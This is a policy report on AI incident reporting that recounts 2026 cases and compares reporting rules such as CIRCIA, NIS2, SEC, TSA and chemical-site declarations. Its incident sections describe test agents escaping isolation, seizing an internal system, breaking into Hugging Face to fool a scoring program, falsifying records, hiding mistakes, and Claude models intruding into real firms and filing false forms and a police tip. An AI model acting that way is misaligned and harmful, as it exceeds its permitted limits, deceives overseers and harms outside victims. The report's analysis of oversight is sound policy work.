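Identity records can also point to the wrong person. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had stolen paying customers' digital keys to Microsoft's AI service, used them to get in, and sold access to others. Some buyers made fake sexual images of celebrities. The accounts belonged to real customers who would have passed an identity check. Microsoft could trace the group only by following the stolen keys to the website and tools that used them.

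### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August report.

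| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another in an internal OpenAI system |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of the messages and the forbidden access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the internal system |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test but advise that they need not stop it |
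| 4–5 July | The system fails; staff discover that someone has taken it over and shut it down |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy private data and code |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
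| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

OpenAI detected the suspicious activity eight days after the break-in began, and took another day to connect it to Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had acted alone. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its public statement of 21 July that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. It had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At that point, the FBI could not have known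 which company to contact.

Someone at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, and others investigated the agents' activity in June. But OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the improvised message board or understand its significance. The company had much of the information it needed, but that information had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

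If the law had required OpenAI to report a control incident within 72 hours of noticing it, the alert of 27 June would have made a report due by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Counting from the discovery of 5 July instead, the deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the break-in. An official reading either report could have asked why the tests should continue. But OpenAI's on-call staff, who knew the system better than any official, had thought on 27 June that it was safe to continue, and an official who relied on their explanation might have agreed.

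OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a reporting deadline of several days would not have helped once the attack was under way. To help, a report would have had to come at the earlier warning signs, when staff still had days or weeks to act.

Notice of OpenAI's training runs and clusters would have been even less useful. Officials would have learned from it that the company was building advanced models, which everybody already knew. A description of the test environment might have falsely reassured them, since OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated". Independent testers trying to break out of it would have had a better chance of finding the flaws.

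OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This monitoring uses AI to examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and staff must pause an experiment if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. If the claim is right, better internal monitoring could have prevented the break-in without any report to the government. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and its outside investigators did not check it.

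### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. The two organisations published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. According to the report, the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained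 their answers.

METR and Redwood also concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that the models did so to obtain test solutions. A government relying only on that account would have had a less accurate idea of what to guard against.

But OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. Three people spent six days at its offices over three visits. They could study events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the warning signs in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. As a result, they could say little about why the company failed to stop the agents, though they could describe much of what the agents did.

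OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR could tell readers whether a removal was important, and it said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators, but said it stood by its findings.

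The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found several mistakes in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it was misleading overall. METR also estimated that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7 per cent of the records, but it found no large-scale falsification.

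### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led directly to the discovery of other break-ins. On 23 July, two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents the next day. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April.

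The models had to find secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it about an hour later. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

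Anthropic informed Irregular and tried to notify all three victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the victims, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. A law requiring a report within days of detection would have changed little, because Anthropic acted within a week of finding the incidents. The larger problem was that the first break-in went undiscovered for three months. A simple check of the internet connection before the tests could have prevented all three break-ins.

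Anthropic later checked far more records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that this brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The small number is somewhat reassuring, but it is only as reliable as the company's search.

In another incident that soon came to light, Hoefer explains, a Claude model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a US visa form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted the form there. It filed 20 incomplete applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one dated from May and the other 19 from August. None had been processed when Anthropic discovered them. If the company had caught the first application promptly, it would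 have had more than two months to prevent the rest.

On 18 July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company noticed in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent, according to dates in Hoefer and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had never seen the tip because their website had marked it as spam, so earlier notice would have made no practical difference. A more convincing tip, however, could have wasted investigators' time for weeks. Anthropic also briefed the White House on incidents that involved government agencies, and notified each agency.

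The public learned of another OpenAI incident from journalists. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) summarised a Reuters report in early September that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and the company had declined to disclose it. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report. If OpenAI had noticed the attack at the time, a prompt report might have led officials to ask about its tests well before July.

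OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest occurred the previous October. In some, models uploaded files to public websites without permission or searched for other people's login keys. In others, they hid mistakes or invented missing data. Several would probably count as control incidents under the federal guidance of October 2026, although few involved serious harm to outsiders. Before then, companies had no agreed American definition of a reportable incident.

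### Delays and gaps in the public record

The dates below are the earliest that the companies, courts or news organisations have made public.

| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Victims or authorities knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Google's AI secrets | May 2022 | December 2023 | FBI by January 2024 | March 2024 |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | OpenAI did not tell the FBI | July 2024 |
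| Espionage campaign using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days of detection | November 2025 |
| Claude break-ins at three organisations | April 2026 | 24 July | Two victims by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents at a German website | May 2026 | By September | European Commission by September | September |
| False visa applications | May 2026 | By early October | State Department by early October | 9 October |
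| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; FBI by 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

In most of the incidents at Google and Anthropic, the longest delay came before the company noticed anything. A strict reporting deadline could not have shortened that delay, though the threat of an inspection might have led the companies to monitor more closely. OpenAI knew about its 2023 intrusion within months but kept it secret for more than a year, so a duty to report would have had its greatest effect there.

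Most of the detailed accounts of escaped agents come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their competitors may be no safer, because a company that never searches its records has no incidents to publish. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of escapes even for these two companies. Anthropic found harmful intrusions in six of its original 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that figure covers only certain security tests and excludes any intrusions the reviewers missed.

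Companies also decide when to reveal each part of an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and on 28 July it added that its models had accessed accounts on four other services. It did not give a full account of the missed warnings in May and June until 26 August. Some of the delay was reasonable, because the investigation was continuing and errors in early statements could mislead victims. But outsiders couldn't tell which details OpenAI left out because it was unsure of them and which it left out to protect itself.

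OpenAI's new disclosure policy, announced with the six incidents in September, sets deadlines of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. More complicated cases, which generally include those involving outside organisations, take longer. The longest timeline will therefore often apply to incidents with outside victims, who most need to know quickly. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. The company can change the policy at any time.

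Even members of Congress have had trouble getting answers. Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, complained to Anthropic on 2 September that its reply to an earlier letter left most of his questions at least partly unanswered. Anthropic had not said how often its internally used models had broken out of their permitted environments in the past year or whether it had told any government body when they did, and it had not released the logs he wanted. Casar could publicise the refusal, but a letter from one member of Congress does not compel a company to answer.

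Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold some records, since logs of a successful attack can expose a victim's weaknesses or help others repeat the attack. It promised to publish a lightly edited transcript of one incident and to discuss an independent review with METR. Investigators could examine any withheld records confidentially. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the terms OpenAI had set for METR and Redwood. The commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it examines plane crashes, and suggested that Congress might have to require this for severe incidents.

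## Incident reporting rules in other critical infrastructure

Several other industries already have to report cyberattacks. Most of their rules require event reports, so they offer some evidence of how well similar requirements might work for thefts, tampering and escaped agents at AI developers.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in many industries to report cyber incidents to CISA once the agency finishes the detailed rule. Electricity companies follow standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and report to the Department of Energy. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipelines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about serious incidents. Each EU member country writes NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive,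 into its own law.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing the incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Subpoena, then contempt of court; possible loss of federal contracts | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests |
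| Electricity: NERC standard | Compromise or disruption of important grid control systems, or an attempt | One hour after identifying a successful attack; end of the next day for an attempt | CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day | Confidential |
| Electricity: Department of Energy form | Cyber event that interrupts the grid or could affect its reliability | One or six hours, depending on severity | Department of Energy | Civil or criminal penalties | The department publishes summaries |
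| Pipelines: TSA directive | Actual or suspected cyber incident | 24 hours after identifying it | CISA | Civil fines | Protected as sensitive security information |
| Stock market: SEC rule | Cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | Investors | SEC enforcement and shareholder lawsuits | Fully public |
| EU: NIS2 | Incident that seriously disrupts a service, costs the company heavily or considerably harms others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National authority or response team | For the most important companies, up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, or more if a country chooses | Usually confidential, but authorities can inform the public |

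A short deadline achieves little if few incidents meet the definition. In 2016, electricity companies reported no cyberattacks under NERC's one-hour rule. That year the Department of Energy received four reports under its own definition, and a federal response team dealt with 59 incidents in the energy sector, though that figure isn't directly comparable because it includes oil and gas companies. Federal energy regulators doubted that zero was a true picture, and in 2018 they told NERC to include attempted attacks. California's AI law could similarly produce no reports of stolen model weights, because a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury.

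Companies can also face too many reporting rules at once. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. If a spy stole a leading developer's weights, the developer might have to tell CISA within 72 hours, investors within four business days and the European AI Office within five days. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposed rule would let a company skip the CISA report if it had to send much the same information just as quickly to another federal agency that had an agreement to share it with CISA. State and European deadlines would still apply.

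### CIRCIA's clocks and its unfinished rule

CISA proposed rules for implementing the law in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (April 2024). A company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable one had occurred, which could be months after an intruder entered its network. It would have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too minor to report otherwise.

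Suppose a company concludes at noon on Monday that ransomware has disabled its main systems, and pays the attackers at noon on Tuesday. It could report the payment by noon on Wednesday and the attack by noon on Thursday, or report both together by noon on Thursday.

The company would have to describe what the attackers reached, how they got in, which flaws they used and how it had responded. It would also have to describe its defences, so CISA would get some of the information in a standing report, but only from companies that had suffered an incident. The company would send updates until it told CISA the incident was over, and would keep its logs and other evidence for at least two years after its last report.

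CISA proposed no fine for failing to report. If the agency suspected that a company had hidden an incident, it would first ask for information. It could issue a subpoena 72 hours later and, if the company still refused, ask the Justice Department to take the company to court. This process would work fairly well after a journalist or victim had exposed an incident, but it would do much less to deter a company that expected nobody to find out.

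CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final CIRCIA rule. It also missed a later target of September 2026, reported in SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The government appears not to have issued the rule by 6 December, so CIRCIA did not yet require any company to report.

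CISA expected its proposed reporting rule to cost more than $2.6 billion by 2033 and to produce over 200,000 reports, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That is roughly $13,000 per report, including the government's own costs. The money is well spent only if CISA can read the reports quickly and warn other companies. Geller reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (September 2026) that the agency was still short of staff.

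In November, CISA introduced a more detailed form for the reports it already receives, most of which are voluntary. The form uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that analysts can spot links between attacks that look unrelated. A CISA official quoted by Mascellino said that what one organization detects helps protect others.

### AI companies and incidents that CIRCIA would cover

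The proposal has no category for AI, but it would cover any company in a critical infrastructure sector, including information technology, that is too big to count as a small business. Smaller information technology companies would also be covered if they knowingly supplied technology to the federal government or sold certain kinds of sensitive software. Leading AI developers and cloud providers would therefore probably have to report. The final rule could still be narrower. Many commenters asked for that, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted in October that the government had not released its text.

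CISA defined a covered incident as a substantial one "experienced by a covered entity". The incident must seriously affect the company's own systems, data or services, or involve unauthorised access to them through a supplier.

| Event at an AI developer | Would the developer have to report it under the proposal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies model weights | Almost certainly | A serious loss of confidentiality counts, even if nobody is hurt |
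| An employee secretly alters training data | Probably, if the developer notices | The change damages the integrity of its data |
| The developer collects a poisoned web page | Probably not | Nobody broke into its systems |
| An agent takes over one of the developer's internal systems | Arguable | The agent was running there with permission but exceeded its limits |
| An agent breaks into another company | Not for the harm to that company | The victim experienced the incident |
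| An agent sends a false form to a public website | No | The agent did not compromise any system |

CIRCIA would thus cover the theft of weights much better than California's law does, but it would not cover most control incidents. It would also do little to reveal attackers who rent computing, because a cloud provider whose customer attacks somebody else has not suffered an incident itself.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 would have been partly covered. If Hugging Face met the size or sector test, it would have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of recognising it, even though it could not yet name the attacker. OpenAI would not have had to report the harm done to Hugging Face. But it might have had to report that its agents had taken over one of its own systems, which staff discovered on 4–5 July, because the definition covers incidents of any cause.

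OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that the agents were running on the company's computers with its permission, and pointed to an exception for attacks carried out in good faith at the owner's specific request. That exception suits a security company hired to test a network, but it fits poorly here because OpenAI had not asked its agents to seize that system. If OpenAI had reported the incident, CISA would have had a description of the agents' methods by 8 July, and analysts might have recognised them in Hugging Face's report about a week later. OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July.

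European cybersecurity law has a similar gap. NIS2 names cloud providers and data-centre operators, but not AI developers. Detailed EU rules from 2024 require a cloud provider to report an incident that could let someone steal its trade secrets, and these would probably include the weights of its own models. Under NIS2, companies must report incidents that disrupt or endanger their own services, but reporting near misses is voluntary.

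### The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and finance. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* proposed that the president add AI. The new sector would include model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI services.

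CISA has suggested four tests for adding a new critical infrastructure sector. Its members must provide common functions, a disruption must be capable of doing severe damage to the country, existing rules must be inadequate, and coordination with the government must help. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that AI meets all four. Many businesses depend on a few models, so a flaw in one can spread to everything built on it. In July 2025, for example, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

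Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argued that because data centres are not a designated sector, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them.

If the president designated AI as critical infrastructure, the main change would be a lead agency for the sector. Officials would include AI in the national plan for managing infrastructure risks, identify the most important companies, and have intelligence agencies assess threats to them and share what they could. Companies in the sector could also receive free security software, help after an attack and current intelligence on threats, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. This is the two-way exchange that Laube and Böhme's model supports,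 and companies might welcome it.

Designation as critical infrastructure would not by itself require developers to declare training runs or clusters, submit models for testing or meet a security standard. Energy is a designated sector, but electricity companies face fines because Congress passed a separate law on grid reliability. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for further measures, including a CISA task force to audit AI data centres and develop enforceable standards.

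The group expected designation to bring AI companies under CIRCIA, but the 2024 proposal would probably already cover the largest ones as information technology companies. Designation would settle doubtful cases, such as a developer that does not see itself as part of that sector. It would not change the definition of an incident, so an AI agent's attack on an outsider would still count as the victim's incident.

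Former officials interviewed by CyberScoop saw practical problems too. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead. The proposal favours CISA, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have had larger roles in the Trump administration's AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management centre, said the existing 16 sectors were "all over the place" in how well they worked. Both still expected the government to treat at least some AI developers as critical infrastructure eventually.

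The government may also have a quicker option. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI, a programme under which CISA can call meetings about new threats and its director can add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could use it to bring in five or six developers without defining the whole AI industry, which ranges from chip factories to chatbots. But Kolasky thought it was too early to know whether the programme would work better than the arrangements it replaced.

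The government's 2024 decision not to designate space systems as a critical infrastructure sector also weakens the argument. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that space companies already had regulators, while no agency had comparable authority over AI, and that threats such as data poisoning had no parallel elsewhere. These differences are real, but the group also argued that AI was embedded in government, defence, finance, energy and software, which is close to the reason officials gave for not designating space.

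Critical infrastructure designation looks more useful for helping AI companies defend themselves than for giving officials a view of private training. If officials want to learn about escaped agents, Congress or a regulator would have to require reports about them directly.

### Pipeline rules after the Colonial attack

The US government hurriedly abandoned voluntary incident reporting for pipelines after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's office network with ransomware on 7 May 2021. The company shut down a pipeline that supplied almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, restarted it five days later and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The attackers had got in with the password of an old remote-access account that did not require a second login check.

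Until then, TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines. It had offered Colonial a security review before the attack, but the company put it off. Voluntary reporting partly worked, because Colonial told the FBI on the day of the attack and the FBI then brought in CISA. But CISA's acting director told senators that Colonial probably would not have contacted his agency on its own. A report to one agency did not automatically go to the agency best placed to warn other pipelines.

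Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, TSA ordered the operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. The operators also had to name a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and tell the government where their practices fell short of TSA's guidelines. Incidents included events that a company was still investigating, so operators could not wait until they were certain before reporting. AI developers do not have such clear instructions about the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure.

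TSA's second directive, in July 2021, required specific protections. Better login checks might have kept Colonial's attackers out, which reporting alone would not have done. Operators complained that some of the measures did not suit the old equipment that runs pipelines. In July 2022, TSA let them choose their own methods of reaching set goals, subject to its approval. By then it had also extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours. TSA did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024.

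A government can thus require reporting very quickly after a crisis, but may have to correct the details later. Congress had already given TSA the power to issue emergency security directives, an advantage that AI regulators lack. But TSA's pipeline security staff was small. Government auditors found in 2018 that it had varied between one and 14 people since 2010.

The public has no clear measure of whether the pipeline rules have worked. The reports are confidential, and operators had to adopt new protections soon after they had to start reporting. Even if attacks on pipelines fell, outsiders could not easily tell which requirement had helped.

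### Studies of disclosure and information sharing

The evidence is better for laws that require companies to tell customers about stolen personal data. American states adopted these laws at different times, beginning with California in 2003. In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used the differences in timing to compare identity theft across states from 2002 to 2009, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

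The result suggests that a duty to disclose can reduce harm, but the effect is modest and uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with data up to 2006, found a reduction of just under 2 per cent. The researchers relied on complaints by consumers, many of whom never learn how a thief got their details. They also could not fully determine whether the reduction came from companies improving their security to avoid embarrassment or from customers protecting themselves after a warning.

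The second explanation does not apply well to stolen AI models, because people at risk from a stolen model may have no way to protect themselves comparable to cancelling a leaked card number. A warning could help more after an agent breaks into a company, since the victim can change its passwords and fix the flaw.

Stock-market evidence suggests that companies hide their worst incidents when they can. A 2018 study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that American companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and others had later revealed. In the month an attack came to light, share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent if the company had disclosed it and 3.6 per cent if the company had withheld it. The researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more serious attacks, and to disclose when investors already suspected that something was wrong.

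The larger fall may partly reflect anger at the concealment, so the gap does not measure severity alone. The study also could not include attacks that stayed secret. It covers a period before the SEC adopted its present rule in 2023, so it supports compulsory disclosure but does not show that the rule works. Share prices measure losses to investors rather than to outsiders.

Voluntary sharing can decline sharply. CISA runs a free automated system through which companies and agencies exchange signs of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses. In a September 2024 report, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of signs shared through it fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

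The 93 per cent figure shows how fragile a voluntary system can be if it depends on a few contributors. It does not measure how much less informed the country became, since one timely warning can be worth more than thousands of old addresses, and companies may have shared information in other ways. The inspector general had already reported in 2020 that the shared information often lacked the context people needed to act on it. Compulsory reports could increase the supply, but analysts would still need to add the missing context.

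### Anthropic's duties as a listed company

Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so it must follow the SEC's rules. It must publicly describe the nature, scope, timing and likely effect of any cyber incident that a reasonable investor would consider important, within four business days of deciding that the incident meets that standard. It can't unreasonably delay that decision. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the attorney general can postpone disclosure if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

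A theft of Claude's weights would very probably qualify as a reportable incident under the SEC rule. The false visa applications and the false murder tip of 2026 probably would not, because they had little effect on the company's value. The rule is in any case a poor fit for an AI agent's attack on another organisation, because the SEC defines an incident by the danger to the listed company's own systems and information. Anthropic might still have to mention such an attack elsewhere in its filings if it led to a large lawsuit or investigation.

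Anthropic must also describe in its annual reports how it manages cybersecurity risks and who oversees them. These descriptions are public. They will be much less detailed than the answers the Department of Commerce sought in 2024, partly because companies write them for investors and don't want to help attackers. As listed companies, Alphabet and Meta already have the same duties. Privately owned developers do not, although the theft of their model weights could be just as dangerous.

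### When the company is the source of the attack

Cyber reporting rules generally treat the reporting company as a victim. A bank that reports an intrusion can hope for sympathy and help, and its report may lead police to the culprit. A developer whose AI agent has attacked a third party is reporting something closer to its own fault. That gives it more reason than the bank to keep quiet, and gives officials more reason to check what it reports.

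The victim's report can partly make up for this. Officials could learn about many of an agent's attacks through CIRCIA reports if the victims were large enough to be covered and noticed the intrusion. But the first two victims Anthropic contacted in July 2026 had not noticed Claude's break-ins, so only Anthropic's records could reveal them.

Pipeline companies already have both kinds of duty. An operator reports cyberattacks against it to CISA. When a pipeline leaks, explodes or seriously injures someone, the operator must notify a national emergency centre within an hour of confirming it. This second duty depends on what has escaped and whom it could hurt, not on whether the company is a victim. A rule for AI agents could work like the second duty, requiring a developer to report whenever its agent entered an outsider's system without permission, even if the developer's own network was unharmed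 and nobody had complained.

Colonial's record also shows the limits of such a rule. In August 2020, nine months before the ransomware attack, two teenagers found petrol leaking from its pipeline in a North Carolina nature reserve. Colonial reported the leak promptly but first estimated the spill at 63,000 gallons, a figure it eventually raised to about 2 million. Officials relying on the first report would have badly misjudged the danger. An AI developer's early account of an escaped agent could be just as wrong, so a regulator would need updated reports and the power to examine the logs itself.

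## Rules that make dangerous facilities declare what they hold

Some American rules have gone further than incident reporting by requiring chemical plants, nuclear fuel factories and some laboratories to tell the government what dangerous material they hold. These standing reports are the closest existing model for a duty to declare AI training runs and clusters.

### How the chemical programme worked

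The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them near people's homes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the steps in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015):

1. The department listed 322 chemicals and set a minimum quantity and concentration for each. A site had to declare butane, which is flammable, if it held at least 10,000 pounds. For oxygen difluoride, which a terrorist could steal to use as a weapon, the minimum was 15 pounds.
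2. The company filled in an online survey with the site's location and the chemicals and quantities there.
3. Officials estimated the harm if a terrorist released, stole or sabotaged the chemicals. They sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers and required no security plan from the rest.
4. A company with a high-risk site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a plan to meet 18 security standards, which covered access control, background checks and cybersecurity, among other things. It could choose its own methods. Inspectors visited before the department approved the plan.
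5. Inspectors returned to check that the company was following the plan. If it ignored an order to fix a problem, the department could fine it up to $25,000 a day or close the site.

Companies had 60 days to declare a newly acquired chemical, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*. High-risk sites also had 60 days to report any important change in what they held or how they stored it.

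The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal for AI covered only the early steps and included no security standard for companies or programme of inspections.

### Missing and mistaken declarations

By 2015, about 37,000 chemical sites had filed, and the department had classed about 2,900 as high-risk. Nobody knew how many others should have filed. When officials compared their records with those of the Environmental Protection Agency, about 3,300 sites seemed to be missing from the department's. Nearly half had already filed. Another 1,056 had to file as a result of the check, but only 24 of them turned out to be high-risk, with 44 still under assessment.

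A single missing declaration can still matter. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The owner had told state officials about the chemical but had not declared it to the Department of Homeland Security. When the department asked all 50 states for their lists of chemical sites, only 14 provided them. By June 2018 the department was reviewing 43 lists from 34 states, as Anderson (2019) of GAO told a Senate committee.

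Many of the declarations that companies did submit were wrong. Companies with toxic chemicals had to calculate how far a dangerous cloud could spread, and GAO estimated that at least 44 per cent of them reported the wrong distance. One site with over 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was at least 2.4, which understated the area in danger by a factor of seven. GAO's central estimate was that such errors had put 85 high-risk sites in the wrong category, though the true number could have been as high as 543.

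Some of these errors may have been innocent. Companies used the same online calculator for environmental rules, which, unlike the security rules, let them allow for walls and drains that would contain a leak. The department solved the problem in 2016 by asking for the quantities and calculating the distance itself. Officials also began checking declarations by hand and had rejected 1,956 by February 2018, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018).

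An AI rule could avoid the same mistake by having companies report how many chips of each model they have. Officials, rather than the companies, could then calculate a cluster's theoretical speed, which depends on the number format.

The department's own judgements also changed. In 2018, after reassessing 29,195 sites with a better method, it classed 3,500 as high-risk. It had assessed 889 of these before without placing them in a tier. It also dropped 430 sites it had previously considered high-risk. Some of these sites had changed what they stored, but others were reclassified only because the method had improved. This happened even though the department had experts, a fixed list of chemicals and a decade of practice, so officials who set up a similar system for AI should expect to misjudge many companies at first.

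### Inspections and their results

The department collected declarations much faster than it could act on them. Most companies filed between 2007 and 2009, but inspectors did not start checking compliance with approved plans until September 2013. That year, GAO estimated that reviewing the backlog of about 3,120 security plans would take seven to nine years. The department then simplified its process, and by April 2015 GAO expected the remaining 929 plans to take nine to twelve months.

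Early inspections found that 34 of 69 sites had not put all the promised protections in place on time. Between October 2013 and May 2018, the department completed 3,553 compliance inspections and issued only two orders for corrective action. At one of those sites, the plan described a chain-link fence and an alarm on the cage where the chemicals were kept, but inspectors found neither.

Two orders in 3,553 inspections could mean that nearly every site was secure, or that inspectors were lenient. Officials said they preferred to help companies fix problems. The inspectors' findings are more useful than the number of orders. Kelly Murray, who ran the programme at CISA, reported in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that inspectors were making about 160 visits a month, and on more than a third of them found security gaps that companies then had to fix.

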